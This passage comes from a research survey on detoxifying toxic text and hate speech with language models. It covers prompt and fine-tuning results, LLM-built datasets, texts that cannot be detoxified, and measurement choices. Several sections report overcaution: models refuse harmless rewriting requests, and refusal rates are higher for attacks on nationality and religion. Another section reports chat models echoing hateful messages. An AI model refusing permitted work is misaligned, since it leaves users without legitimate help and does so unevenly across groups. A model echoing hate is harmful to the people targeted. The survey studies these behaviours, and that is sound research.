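They then added examples to the prompt. For each new sentence, they used a search tool to find the ten most similar toxic sentences in the training data and included these with their human rewrites. Later versions used only examples in the same language as the sentence and listed toxic words to avoid. The list included any toxic words in the sentence, plus five others chosen at random.

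| Prompt | Average over nine languages | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 0.380 | 0.525 |
| Ten similar examples added | 0.403 | 0.527 |
| Examples in the same language only | 0.409 | 0.532 |
| List of toxic words added | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Most similar example placed last | 0.420 | 0.527 |
| Different search model | 0.424 | 0.537 |

These are 2024 automatic scores, so they can't be compared with the 2025 scores. All the gains came from changes to the prompt, because the system didn't select among several outputs. About two thirds of the total improvement came from the examples, once they were in the right language.

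The final prompt improved on the zero-shot one mostly in languages other than English, and in English it scored only 0.012 higher. In Ukrainian the score rose from 0.507 to 0.615, and in Russian from 0.461 to 0.540. Řehulka and Šuppa also tried translating the whole prompt into the language of the sentence, but this didn't improve the results much and made them worse in Hindi and Amharic.

### Adding a list of toxic words (2026)

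El Attar and colleagues used the 2025 test sentences to compare zero-shot prompting with fine-tuning in all fifteen languages. They gave each model the two instructions described earlier, a bare one and a longer one that listed the sentence's toxic words. They trained the fine-tuned models on about 35,000 sentence pairs in the original nine languages. The table shows the average joint scores, which they calculated in much the same way as the 2024 contest did.

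| Model | Bare instruction | With toxic words listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, zero-shot | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, zero-shot | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| mT5, fine-tuned | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Aya-101, fine-tuned | 0.42 | 0.45 |

With the longer instruction, GPT-4.1 mini scored higher than the fine-tuned mT5 and almost as high as Aya-101, an open multilingual model. It beat Aya-101 in Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Italian and Japanese, but Aya-101 scored slightly higher on average, both in the languages it had been trained on (0.48 against 0.44) and in the other six (0.40 against 0.37).

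The study can't show how much of the improvement came from the word list, because the longer instruction also told the model to keep the original meaning and style. Part of the gain may also reflect a poor starting point. In Ukrainian, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 0.03 to 0.51, which suggests that the bare instruction had failed almost completely. El Attar and colleagues machine-translated their prompts and acknowledge that translation errors may have affected the results. An unclear translation of "detoxify" could greatly weaken the bare instruction, which contains little else.

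In English, the longer instruction raised GPT-4.1 mini's score only from 0.52 to 0.53. Řehulka and Šuppa's additions had just as little effect in English, so extra guidance may help most in languages where a model handles the basic instruction badly. The joint score also rewards overlap with the human rewrites, which favours the lighter editing that the longer instruction produced. El Attar and colleagues did not have anyone rate the outputs.

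The study was presented in May 2026, but the newer of its two prompted models dates from 2025. More capable models have since appeared, so these scores show how older models performed.

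## GPT-4o mini as a rewriter, and texts that cannot be detoxified (ParaDeHate, 2025)

The leading systems in the TextDetox contests relied on human-written rewrites, either as training data or as examples in a prompt. Few such rewrites exist for hate speech. In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) tried to create more by using zero-shot prompts to give GPT-4o mini all the tasks that crowd workers had done for ParaDetox. The resulting dataset, ParaDeHate, pairs 8,276 hateful texts with non-hateful versions. GPT-4o mini was good at removing offensive wording, but it refused to rewrite about 30% of the texts, and there is little evidence that the rewrites kept the original meaning.

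Some hateful texts may have no harmless version that means the same thing. Most datasets in this field leave such texts out, which inflates published scores.

### Three prompts in place of three crowd tasks

ParaDeHate first prompts GPT-4o mini to "translate" a text into a neutral, non-offensive version that preserves its core meaning and intent. The model must keep numbers and mentions of users and add no commentary. If it refuses, it receives a much longer version of the prompt that explains the value of respectful communication and warns that personal comments "would destroy the translation system".

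The same model then checks whether the original and the rewrite mean the same, and finally whether the rewrite contains toxic or offensive content, with a yes-or-no output each time. A pair should enter the dataset only if it passes both checks.

Yuan and colleagues chose GPT-4o mini over the larger GPT-4o because it seemed to refuse less often. In a trial on 20 toxic sentences, GPT-4o mini rewrote 16 and GPT-4o rewrote 14, a difference too small to mean much.

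They also compared the model's answers with two automatic measures. They counted a pair as having the same meaning if a sentence-embedding model gave it a similarity above 0.70, and a rewrite as toxic if a toxicity classifier scored it above 0.9. They seem to have used these thresholds only to measure agreement with GPT-4o mini, not to remove pairs.

### How the model compared with crowd workers

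Yuan and colleagues first tried the method on the toxic sentences in ParaDetox, which gave them 19,726 pairs. They trained one BART model on these pairs and another on the human rewrites.

| Training data | Style accuracy | Similarity to source | Fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human rewrites | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini's rewrites | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

ParaDeHate concludes that GPT-4o mini's data is "on par with human annotations", but a fall in similarity from 0.85 to 0.70 is large. Some of the fall probably reflects the crowd workers' lighter editing, and the rest could be lost meaning. Nobody rated the rewrites, so it is impossible to tell how much meaning was lost.

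An earlier study, *LLMs to Replace Crowdsourcing For Parallel Data Creation?* (2024), did include human ratings. It describes a version of ParaDetox written by language models. A rewriter trained on this version matched one trained on the human-written data on automatic scores and did better in manual evaluation. This is encouraging, but the researchers intervened in the models' internal activity instead of relying on prompts alone, and they again used sentences that people had already managed to rewrite.

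The cost is not in dispute. ParaDeHate cost $3.39, or about 0.04 cents per pair, compared with about 4 cents per pair for ParaDetox.

### What happened to 11,905 hateful texts

For ParaDeHate, Yuan and colleagues collected posts labelled hateful in four existing datasets, mostly from Twitter, Reddit and Gab. From the largest dataset, they used only posts that annotators from all five participating regions had considered hateful.

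| Stage | Number of texts |
| --- | --- |
| Collected | 11,905 |
| Refused with the first prompt | 4,103 |
| Rewritten with the longer prompt | 474 |
| Still refused | 3,629 |
| Failed the meaning check | none reported |
| Failed the toxicity check | none reported |
| In the final dataset | 8,276 |

The refusals account for all the losses, since 11,905 − 4,103 + 474 = 8,276. Either GPT-4o mini approved all its own rewrites, the researchers counted failed checks as refusals, or they didn't apply the checks to this data. The paper doesn't specify which.

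Probably not all 8,276 rewrites deserve approval. One printed example is a post about the US politician Maxine Waters. The writer says that Donald Trump called her "low iq" but forgot to add a string of racist and sexist insults. In the rewrite, Trump "did not include additional negative descriptors". The original post attacked Waters, but the rewrite reads like a neutral report about Trump.

The other printed examples are mostly easier, and some are barely hate speech. In one, the writer complains about people who agree with everything the writer says. In another, the writer asks somebody to choke a golf spectator who keeps yelling "mashed potatoes", and the model changed this to a request to stop him. High scores on ParaDeHate therefore partly reflect the same kind of cleaning up that ParaDetox tests.

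### One model as writer and judge

In ParaDetox, different people wrote and checked the rewrites. When one model does both jobs, it can repeat its mistakes. If it rewrites an insult as a polite request, it will probably also accept the request as a fair version of the insult when it checks the pair. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the checks with "Don't you have a brain?" and its rewrite, "Could you please consider a different perspective?" The rewrite keeps the disagreement but drops the claim that the other person is stupid, so a careful human judge might well decide that the meaning has changed.

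Their evidence against this worry is the agreement between GPT-4o mini and the automatic measures. Cohen's kappa was 0.55 for meaning and 0.72 for toxicity. With $p_o$ for the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ for the rate expected by chance, kappa is:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If the model and the similarity measure each approved 80% of the pairs, they would agree on 68% of them by chance. A kappa of 0.55 would then mean that they agreed on about 86% and disagreed on about one pair in seven. Yuan and colleagues did not have people settle such disagreements.

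The agreement figures also come from the trial on ParaDetox. No equivalent figures exist for the hate speech, where meaning is harder to judge. The toxicity figure is reassuring about swearing, but the meaning figure is weak evidence, because sentences that express opposite opinions on the same topic can have high similarity scores.

### A rewriter trained on ParaDeHate

Yuan and colleagues trained BART on 80% of the pairs and kept 10% for testing. The table compares the trained model with three other methods and with GPT-4o mini's rewrites. ParaGeDi is an older system that steers a paraphrasing model towards non-toxic wording.

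| Method | Style accuracy | Similarity to source | Fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| BART trained on ParaDeHate | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| ParaGeDi | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Deleting toxic words | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Copying the input | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

BART has the best balance of scores among the methods that don't use GPT-4o mini directly. Yuan and colleagues say the results confirm the need for training data specific to hate speech. Showing this would have required a comparison with a BART model trained on ParaDetox and tested on the same texts, which they didn't include.

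In the last row, the hateful text is copied unchanged and still gets a style accuracy of 0.31, so the classifier labels almost a third of the originals non-toxic. On ParaDetox, the figure was 0.02. Much of this hate speech (or text labelled as hate speech) apparently contains too little rude language for the classifier to detect, so a style accuracy of 0.98 is weak evidence that the hatred is gone.

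### Several models and a separate selector (SynthDetoxM)

In *SynthDetoxM*, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) used a prompt with ten examples to have nine open models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, rewrite toxic sentences in German, Spanish, French and Russian. A classifier trained to detect refusals filtered those out. For each sentence, the researchers kept the rewrite with the highest product of non-toxicity and similarity to the original, instead of having a model approve its own work. This produced 16,000 pairs, 4,000 per language.

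They also filtered out texts that they considered non-detoxifiable, using a simple rule. If $T(x)$ is the toxicity of the source and $T(y)$ that of the rewrite, the rule amounts to:

$$D = \frac{T(x) - T(y)}{T(x)}, \qquad \text{non-detoxifiable if } D < 0.5$$

This tests whether a rewrite at least halved the toxicity, which has little to do with whether the text has a harmless equivalent. If a model turns a threat with a toxicity of 0.90 into a friendly wish with a toxicity of 0.02, $D$ is 0.98 and the text counts as detoxifiable, even though the rewrite reverses its meaning. The similarity score might catch the reversal later, but only if another model wrote a better rewrite.

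To test the data, Moskovskiy and colleagues trained mT0 on it and scored the results with the joint score from the 2024 contest.

| Method | German | Spanish | Russian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mT0 trained on 400 human pairs per language | 0.446 | 0.344 | 0.472 |
| mT0 trained on 400 model-written pairs per language | 0.460 | 0.402 | 0.475 |
| mT0 trained on all the model-written pairs | 0.482 | 0.470 | 0.546 |
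| Qwen 2.5, prompted with ten examples | 0.402 | 0.443 | 0.428 |

With equal amounts of data, the model-written pairs were clearly better only in Spanish. Most of the advantage in Russian came from having ten times as many pairs. Another table in the paper gives lower scores for the human data, which makes the advantage look bigger. The scores may also favour the model-written pairs because the researchers selected them with the same kinds of metric they used for testing. GPT-4o, as the judge, chose the model trained on all the new data in 59% of comparisons and the one trained on human data in 19%, but no people rated the outputs.

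Using several models to write the rewrites and a separate selector to choose among them is a better design than asking GPT-4o mini to approve its own work. But Moskovskiy and colleagues studied only explicit toxicity, so their results don't answer the question about hate speech.

### Texts whose meaning is the harm

*A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations* (Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024) gives a clearer definition, calling a toxic text non-detoxifiable if removing the toxicity necessarily changes the meaning. The sentence about refusing to rent a flat to people from a certain country is a good example. The paper is an earlier version of the DetoxLLM paper and calls the system GreenLLaMA.

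Their system always attempts a rewrite. Their fine-tuned LLaMA-2 explains why the input is toxic and then writes a non-toxic version. A separate BERT classifier compares the two texts. If it detects a change in meaning, the user sees a warning along with the rewrite.

Khondaker and colleagues trained this classifier on pairs that ChatGPT wrote and then labelled as having the same meaning or not. In one pair, the source tells someone to "Get a nasty ailment and die", and the rewrite hopes that the person recovers and finds peace. ChatGPT correctly labelled the meaning as different. Since a model can reject its own rewrites, it is odder that GPT-4o mini apparently never did so for ParaDeHate.

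The researchers tested the classifier on human rewrites from ParaDetox and on sentences that ParaDetox workers had been unable to rewrite, which the researchers' own system then rewrote. The classifier sorted 82.7% of the pairs correctly, compared with 79.3% for a BERT model trained on ordinary paraphrases, so the special training added only a little.

Sentence-BERT, which compares sentence embeddings, scored exactly 50% with an F1 of 0.67. A system gets these scores if it puts every pair in the same class, presumably "same meaning". This is further reason to doubt the 0.70 threshold in ParaDeHate, which relied on the same kind of model.

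The 82.7% may overstate how well the classifier recognizes changes in meaning. People wrote all the rewrites in one half of the test and a model wrote all those in the other half, so a classifier could do well just by telling light human edits from the model's free paraphrases. A fairer test would use the same writer for both halves.

Khondaker and colleagues also had people judge whether each of 200 texts from various platforms was detoxifiable, and then rate its rewrites. For the detoxifiable texts, 67.5% of their system's rewrites got one of the top two grades, compared with 40.63% for the BART model trained on ParaDetox. These percentages are consistent with 160 detoxifiable texts, which would mean that the raters considered about one text in five non-detoxifiable.

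### How much the datasets leave out

The 2025 TextDetox contest provides some of the best figures on how many texts researchers discard. Dementieva and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 screened 12,601 toxic French sentences from Reddit before a person saw them, and kept the 9,103 it judged could be detoxified. It removed about half of the sentences with a Perspective score of at least 0.75, but only 22% of those between 0.50 and 0.75. The filter therefore made the test easier by removing many of the most toxic sentences. Dementieva and colleagues don't report whether anyone checked the filter's decisions.

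For Japanese, a doctoral student considered 3,488 sentences from an anonymous forum and rewrote 600 of them, or 17%. Some of the others weren't toxic, but most were toxic throughout, so at least two in five of all the sentences had no other content to keep. The flat-rental sentence is a slightly different problem because it has a clear message, but the message itself is prejudiced. Neither kind of text can be rewritten faithfully.

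The Italian team left out tweets that were "excessively severe", and the Hebrew team kept only explicitly offensive comments, which excluded hatred expressed through irony or hints. ParaDetox and APPDIA had already dropped texts that people couldn't rewrite.

This selection limits what the published scores can show. If a share $r$ of texts enters the dataset, and a system succeeds on a share $s$ of those and a share $u$ of the others, its overall success rate is:

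$$S = rs + (1-r)u$$

Most studies report only $s$. In ParaDeHate, GPT-4o mini rewrote 69.5% of the collected texts, with a style accuracy of 0.98 on those it rewrote. If each refusal counts as a failure, $u$ is 0 and the overall figure drops to about 0.68. That figure covers only the removal of toxic wording, and the rate of removing it while keeping the meaning must be lower.

Some of the 3,629 refused texts could have been rewritten. Yuan and colleagues suggest that these texts may be meaningless or "inherently irredeemable", but the longer prompt worked on 474 others after the shorter one had failed, and refusal rates vary widely between models. Some of the texts that were rewritten probably cannot be detoxified, because GPT-4o mini could always write something polite with a different meaning. The share of hate speech that has a faithful, harmless version is unknown, and it depends on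 how much of the writer's hostility a rewrite has to keep.

### What to do with the rest

When a text cannot be detoxified, a system can soften it, delete it, flag the change in meaning, or decline to rewrite it. The table shows what each option could look like for the flat-rental sentence.

| Choice | Possible result |
| --- | --- |
| Soften | "I would rather not rent a flat to people from that country." |
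| Delete | The sentence disappears. |
| Flag | "I choose my tenants carefully," with a warning that the meaning has changed. |
| Decline | "I can't make this acceptable without changing what it means." |

Softening a post keeps the writer's position, including the prejudice. It may make a discussion less hostile, but it risks making discrimination look respectable. Softening makes more sense for a post that combines a legitimate complaint with hostility than for one that is only an attack.

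Deleting a text is the surest way to remove the harm, and it avoids attributing an invented opinion to the writer. But it also removes anything worthwhile in the text, and mistaken deletions silence people who said nothing hateful. The contest organisers told their annotators to delete even single toxic words only as a last resort.

A warning leaves the decision to the writer, who knows what the text was supposed to mean. But it depends on a good detector. If one text in five is non-detoxifiable and Khondaker and colleagues' classifier is 82.7% accurate on both kinds, then in a set of 1,000 texts it would correctly flag about 165 of the 200 non-detoxifiable ones and wrongly flag about 138 of the other 800. Nearly half of the warnings would be wrong, so users might learn to ignore them. Warnings are also of little use to a website that rewrites comments automatically, without asking their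 writers.

Declining is the most honest response when no faithful rewrite exists, but it leaves the hateful text for a moderator or another system to handle. The writer also can't tell from a bare refusal whether the text can't be detoxified or the model just reacted to a slur. The ParaDetox workers had to give a reason when they couldn't rewrite a sentence, but GPT-4o mini couldn't give one because its prompt required it to return only the transformed text, without disclaimers or explanations.

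## Refusals to rewrite hate speech (Im and colleagues, 2026)

ParaDeHate lost almost a third of its texts because GPT-4o mini refused to rewrite them, but Yuan and colleagues didn't analyse which texts it refused. Im and colleagues analysed refusals by nine models and found that all nine refused some requests to detoxify a text. The models refused more often when the text attacked people for their nationality or religion than when it concerned gender. The study doesn't measure the quality of the rewrites, so a low refusal rate doesn't show that a model kept the writer's meaning.

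### Why a model declines a harmless request

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. A request to write an insult about Mexicans shares many words with a request to clean one up, so a model that reacts to the words instead of the purpose will refuse both. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) cites recent research that traces many of these mistaken refusals to models overgeneralising from wording that looks risky.

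These refusals also conflict with at least one developer's published rules. In its Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) forbids hateful content about protected groups but tells models to comply with requests to paraphrase or translate sensitive text that the user supplies. Its reasoning is that someone who already has a text can do little extra harm with a transformed copy, and it lists content moderation among the legitimate uses. (This version of the document is newer than both of the OpenAI models that Im and colleagues tested.)

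In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 35 harmless instructions that involved sensitive text, such as a request to translate "How to make a bomb" into Spanish. Each model fully or partly refused one or two of them. Im and colleagues also class detoxification as a harmless task involving sensitive text, but most of the refusal rates they report are much higher. Hateful text may trigger refusals more easily than other sensitive text, although the two studies used different models.

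### What counted as a refusal

Im and colleagues call it a full refusal when the model declines to rewrite the text, and a partial refusal when it rewrites the text but adds moral advice or a comment about the original. Their refusal rates include both kinds, and they don't report how many there were of each. A website could often delete the added remarks and use the rewritten text, so the rates overstate how many texts ended up without a rewrite.

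What counts as a partial refusal is also unclear. GPT-3.5's answer to the anti-Islam post in HateRephrase ended with a plea for acceptance, which could count as either moralising or a bad rewrite. One of OpenAI's recommended answers is similarly hard to classify. When a user asks for a roommate advertisement that excludes white people, the answer explains that this would be discriminatory, then supplies an advertisement without the exclusion. Im and colleagues would presumably record a partial refusal if a model handled the flat-rental sentence this way.

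Im and colleagues treat every refusal as false because the instruction is harmless. However, the instruction also requires the model to preserve the original meaning, and a non-detoxifiable text cannot be made non-toxic without changing its meaning. Some of the "false" refusals may therefore have been reasonable.

### The design and the overall rates

The nine models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1, two versions of Qwen, two versions of Gemma, Mistral, and the larger Mixtral. Each received the same zero-shot instruction, "Detoxify the text while preserving the original meaning", with no system prompt (standing instructions from a developer) and default settings.

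The English texts came from ParaDetox (about 15,000), a collection of tweets by Davidson and colleagues (about 20,000) and HateXplain (about 12,000 posts from Twitter and Gab). Im and colleagues removed only the texts labelled neutral or normal, so the results cover language that is offensive but not hateful, as well as hate speech. Microsoft's Phi-4 model then labelled the outputs as refusals or acceptable rewrites.

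| Dataset | Lowest reported rate | Highest reported rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson tweets | 2.7% (Qwen3 30B) | 16.9% (Mistral) |
| ParaDetox | 3.7% (Mixtral) | 20.1% (Gemma 3 27B) |
| HateXplain | 11.8% (GPT-4o mini) | 32.5% (Mixtral) |

On HateXplain, Mistral refused 26.4% of the time and GPT-3.5 19.4%. Mixtral had the lowest refusal rate on ParaDetox but the highest on HateXplain, so a ranking of models on one dataset may not hold on another.

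Im and colleagues suggest that HateXplain caused more refusals because its posts name more social groups. This is plausible, since the toxicity classifier they used rated HateXplain less toxic on average than the Davidson tweets. They didn't test this directly, for example by removing the group names.

GPT-4o mini refused 11.8% of the HateXplain texts, but it had initially refused 34% of the texts collected for ParaDeHate. The ParaDeHate texts all carried a hate speech label, and the prompt was different. A refusal rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, prompt and texts.

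### Which groups the refused texts attacked

To compare targets, Im and colleagues had Phi-4 sort the texts into categories from HolisticBias, a list of identity terms that other researchers had compiled. For each category $c$, they calculated a bias ratio:

$$R_c = \frac{\text{category } c\text{'s share of the refusals}}{\text{category } c\text{'s share of the data}}$$

Suppose a model refuses 1,000 of 10,000 texts. If 1,000 of the texts concern nationality and the model refuses 163 of those, the ratio is:

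$$R_{\text{nationality}} = \frac{163/1{,}000}{1{,}000/10{,}000} = \frac{0.163}{0.100} = 1.63$$

If another 2,000 texts concern gender and the model refuses 162 of them, the ratio is:

$$R_{\text{gender}} = \frac{162/1{,}000}{2{,}000/10{,}000} = \frac{0.162}{0.200} = 0.81$$

The counts are invented, but the ratios are the averages that Im and colleagues report. In this example, the model refuses to rewrite 16.3% of the texts about nationality and 8.1% of those about gender, so texts about nationality are about twice as likely to go without a clean rewrite. The real calculation is slightly more complicated because a text can belong to several categories.

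| Category | Average ratio | Lowest model | Highest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nationality | 1.63 | 1.22 (Llama 3.1) | 1.94 (Mistral) |
| Religion | 1.49 | 1.15 (Llama 3.1) | 1.81 (Mistral) |
| Political ideology | 1.36 | 1.11 (Llama 3.1) | 1.52 (Gemma 3) |
| Sexual orientation | about 1.2 | 0.70 (Mixtral) | 1.43 (GPT-4o mini) |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 | 0.73 (Mixtral) | 0.90 (Qwen3) |

All nine models had ratios above 1 for nationality, religion and political ideology, and below 1 for gender and sex, so these patterns are unlikely to be due to chance. For sexual orientation, the ratio was above 1 for some models and below 1 for others.

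The ratios don't show that the name of a group caused the refusals. The attacks on nationalities may have been more extreme, or harder to rewrite, than the texts about gender. A better test would change only the group named in each sentence.

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, did this for a different task. They inserted the names of 41 groups, one at a time, into 800 requests for harmful content. Among religious groups, the three models they tested refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims. Among nationalities, Mexicans were always among the three targets with the most refusals, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among those with the fewest. The group's name therefore affects refusals by itself, at least when the request is harmful.

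In that study, refusing was the right response, and a high refusal rate protected the group. When the task is to clean up an existing post, refusing works against the group because the attack is more likely to remain unchanged. The broad category of gender and sex may also hide differences between groups. Two of the three models complied least often with requests that targeted transgender people, so Im and colleagues' low average refusal rate for gender doesn't show that models readily rewrite attacks on transgender people.

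The effect of a refusal depends on what the website does next. If it publishes the original comment, people attacked for their nationality or religion will see more unsoftened abuse than others. If it deletes the comment, people who write about immigration, religion or politics will lose more of their posts, including some that the model refused by mistake. Sending refused comments to moderators avoids both outcomes, but the moderators will have to handle more of the attacks on some groups than on others.

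### Toxicity, swearing and language

The models tended to refuse the more toxic texts. On the Davidson tweets, the refused texts were more toxic on average than the full dataset for every model except Mistral, where the two averages were almost equal (0.839 and 0.841). The gap was larger on HateXplain. On ParaDetox, Mistral and Gemma 2 were exceptions, as the texts they refused were less toxic than average.

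Swear words seemed to matter less. They appeared in about half of the refused Davidson tweets, 60% of the refused ParaDetox sentences and only 20% of the refused HateXplain posts, so models often refuse texts without any swearing. But to find out whether swearing makes a refusal more likely, one would have to compare these percentages with the share of all texts that contain swear words. If 70% of all the Davidson tweets contained them, for example, but only 50% of the refused ones did, the models would have refused tweets with swear words less often than tweets without them. The length and grammatical complexity of a text made little difference.

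Im and colleagues also tested five of the models on French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Korean. Spanish had the highest refusal rates, above 40% for Gemma 2, and Chinese had the lowest, as low as 0.44% for GPT-4o mini. Political ideology was the most over-represented category in every language except German, where race and ethnicity was the most over-represented. Gender and sex was slightly over-represented in Spanish but under-represented in English.

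Im and colleagues suspect that the models are worse at recognising harmful content in Chinese. If so, the low rate wouldn't mean they are better at the task. But each language had its own dataset, so the differences may come from the texts. The Chinese texts, for instance, are credited to a study of moderation in games, where insults may be less political than in the other collections.

### How reliable are the labels?

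Two people checked 200 of Phi-4's labels, half of them refusals and half not. They agreed on 94.5% of the outputs, and Phi-4 matched their joint verdict on 87% (Cohen's kappa of 0.74). This is reasonable agreement, but it leaves the low refusal rates very uncertain.

The 26 disagreements could have gone in either direction. If they were evenly split, 13% of the outputs that Phi-4 called refusals were acceptable, and 13% of those it called acceptable were refusals. For a model with a measured rate of 3%, the true rate would then be about five times as high:

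$$0.03 \times 0.87 + 0.97 \times 0.13 \approx 0.15$$

If all 26 were false alarms, a measured 3% would correspond to about 2%. Mixtral's 32.5% would become 37% in the first case and 24% in the second. The finding that some models refuse often is therefore fairly reliable, but the exact rates are not, especially the low ones. Phi-4 also assigned the categories for the bias ratios, so the ratios have a second source of error.

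### Would a clearer prompt help?

The study can't answer this, because Im and colleagues used only one short instruction. They chose it to observe the models' default behaviour, and they acknowledge that other wording might change the results. The instruction gives no reason for the rewrite and doesn't tell the model to leave out commentary, which might have prevented some partial refusals. Im and colleagues also report a way to lower the refusal rate.

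ParaDeHate's longer second prompt worked on 12% of the texts that GPT-4o mini had first refused. Repeating the first prompt might also have worked on some of these texts, since a model's answers can vary between attempts.

Clearer instructions can even increase refusals if they are about the danger instead of the task. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models system prompts that were vague, explicit, or explicit with a default for doubtful cases. Refusals rose from 14.5% of responses with the vague prompts to 17.4% with the most explicit ones, but the models became no better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. All 13 were also more inclined to refuse when the prompt emphasised refusing harmful requests than when it emphasised answering.

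This study gives some reason for optimism about rewriting, although it didn't test detoxification and tried the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on only 28 to 30 requests each. Nearly every request to a tool that only detoxifies comments is legitimate, so the tool has less need than a general chatbot to distinguish good requests from bad ones. A prompt that makes the model more willing to answer could be enough.

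The models in Im and colleagues' study date from 2023 to 2025, so their refusal rates are weak evidence of how often current models refuse to detoxify a text.

### Dropping, retrying or scoring refusals

How researchers handle refusals when they test rewriting can change a result considerably. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 texts. Its 80 rewrites have a style accuracy (STA) of 0.90 and an average joint score (J) of 0.70, and each refusal gets a J of 0.10, as in the invented example about the mayor.

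| Treatment of the 20 refusals | Texts counted | STA | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop them | 80 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Retry, rewrite 5 and drop 15 | 85 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Score them like other outputs | 100 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Count them as failures | 100 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

(The second row assumes that the 5 recovered rewrites are as good as the first 80, which is probably generous.)

Dropping refusals makes J look best because J then covers only the texts that the model agreed to rewrite. This can also distort comparisons between models. For example, suppose two models each get 50 easy texts and 50 hard ones, and both average a J of 0.80 on the easy texts they rewrite and 0.40 on the hard ones. The model that rewrites everything scores 0.60 overall. The other refuses half of the hard texts and scores 0.67 on the rest, which is higher only because it rewrote fewer hard texts.

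*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), for example, had models edit social media posts, used another model to detect refusals, and removed them "to avoid biasing our results". It also reports each model's refusal rate, which helps readers judge the effect of the removal. But removing refusals avoids bias only if the refused texts resemble the rest, and Im and colleagues' results suggest that they often don't. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) raises the same concern about models that guess people's demographic group from their names. Accuracy scores for this task usually leave out refusals, which may be more common for some groups.

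For ParaDeHate, Yuan and colleagues retried the refused texts and dropped those that failed again, which probably changed the makeup of the dataset. GPT-4o mini's bias ratio for nationality was 1.67. If that ratio applied to the 30% of texts it still refused after the retry, the dataset would have lost about half of the texts about nationality. If those texts had made up 10% of the collected texts, they would make up only 7% of the dataset, and a rewriter trained on it would see fewer examples of that kind of hatred.

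The refusal classifier and selection rule that Moskovskiy and colleagues used for SynthDetoxM work well for building a dataset, because if the classifier misses a refusal, the selection rule will usually choose another model's rewrite instead. But the resulting dataset doesn't show how often each model refused.

Scoring refusals like any other output keeps every text in the results, but the effect depends on the metric. Most apologies get the full non-toxicity score, even under the stricter rules of the 2025 TextDetox contest and of *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), so any penalty must come mainly from the similarity score. The hybrid score that Agarwal and colleagues used is much more lenient, which may partly explain LLaMA-2-chat's odd results.

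Counting refusals as failures gives the most realistic figure for a website that needs a rewrite of every comment, but it unfairly penalizes models for refusing texts that cannot be detoxified. Researchers could have people mark such texts in advance and score them separately. They could also report the refusal rate for each targeted group alongside the average score for completed rewrites, since an overall average can obscure the fact that a model refuses mainly attacks on one religion.

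## Instructing a chatbot to avoid toxic replies

When someone sends a chatbot a hateful post without asking for anything, a refusal is one of the better replies, although it fails when the task is to rewrite the post. In *Decoding Hate*, Piot and Parapar (2025) sent more than 26,000 hateful English messages to seven chat models. Some models mostly objected or declined, and others often joined in with the hate. A short instruction almost eliminated this behavior in two of the worst models, but the study didn't test how the instruction affects ordinary conversations.

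### How seven models answered hateful messages

The models received only the messages, with no instruction about how to respond. Of the messages, 4,405 came from CONAN, a group of datasets that pair hateful statements with replies. The other 22,168 came from the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech dataset (DGHS), which contains more slurs and threats.

A classifier then labelled every reply as hateful or not. Two annotators sorted 1,600 replies by hand into six types, with good agreement (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.84). These were the replies to 100 messages from each dataset, drawn from those where the classifier had flagged at least one model's reply as hateful. The percentages in the table therefore overstate how often the models echo hate in general.

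| Model | Hateful, CONAN | Hateful, DGHS | Objected, CONAN | Objected, DGHS | Declined, CONAN | Declined, DGHS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 2 | 80% | 56% | 1% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | 69% | 68% | 14% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Mistral with its "safe prompt" | 32% | 41% | 24% | 16% | 34% | 17% |
| LLaMA 3 | 55% | 61% | 22% | 15% | 0% | 1% |
| Vicuna | 4% | 58% | 84% | 16% | 3% | 2% |
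| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 7% | 96% | 67% | 2% | 13% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 71% | 86% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini Pro | 1% | 1% | 10% | 66% | 81% | 28% |

(The remaining replies continued the conversation neutrally, changed the subject or gave information.)

The two OpenAI models mostly argued with the writer, which researchers call counter-speech. Google's Gemini Pro usually declined to answer the CONAN messages but argued with most of the DGHS messages. Vicuna objected to most of the CONAN messages but echoed most of the cruder ones from DGHS.

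The hand labels are more trustworthy than the classifier, which flagged 21% of Gemini Pro's replies to the full set of DGHS messages as hateful. When Piot and Parapar replaced every flagged reply with a fixed refusal, Gemini Pro's objections in the DGHS sample fell from 66 to 39, so the classifier had mistaken about 27 objections for hate. This may be because an objection often repeats the claim it rejects. The classifier also missed 22 of LLaMA 2's 56 hateful replies to the DGHS messages.

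LLaMA 2 never declined here, which is surprising because Khondaker and colleagues found that a smaller chat version of the same model frequently apologised and declined when they asked it to rewrite toxic text. The prompt format may explain the difference. Developers train chat models on conversations with special markers around each turn, and a model that receives text without them may continue it instead of answering. Some of the printed replies look like continuations. For example, the reply to a message complaining about an award for Black musicians is an unrelated remark about #MeToo that reads like another social media post.

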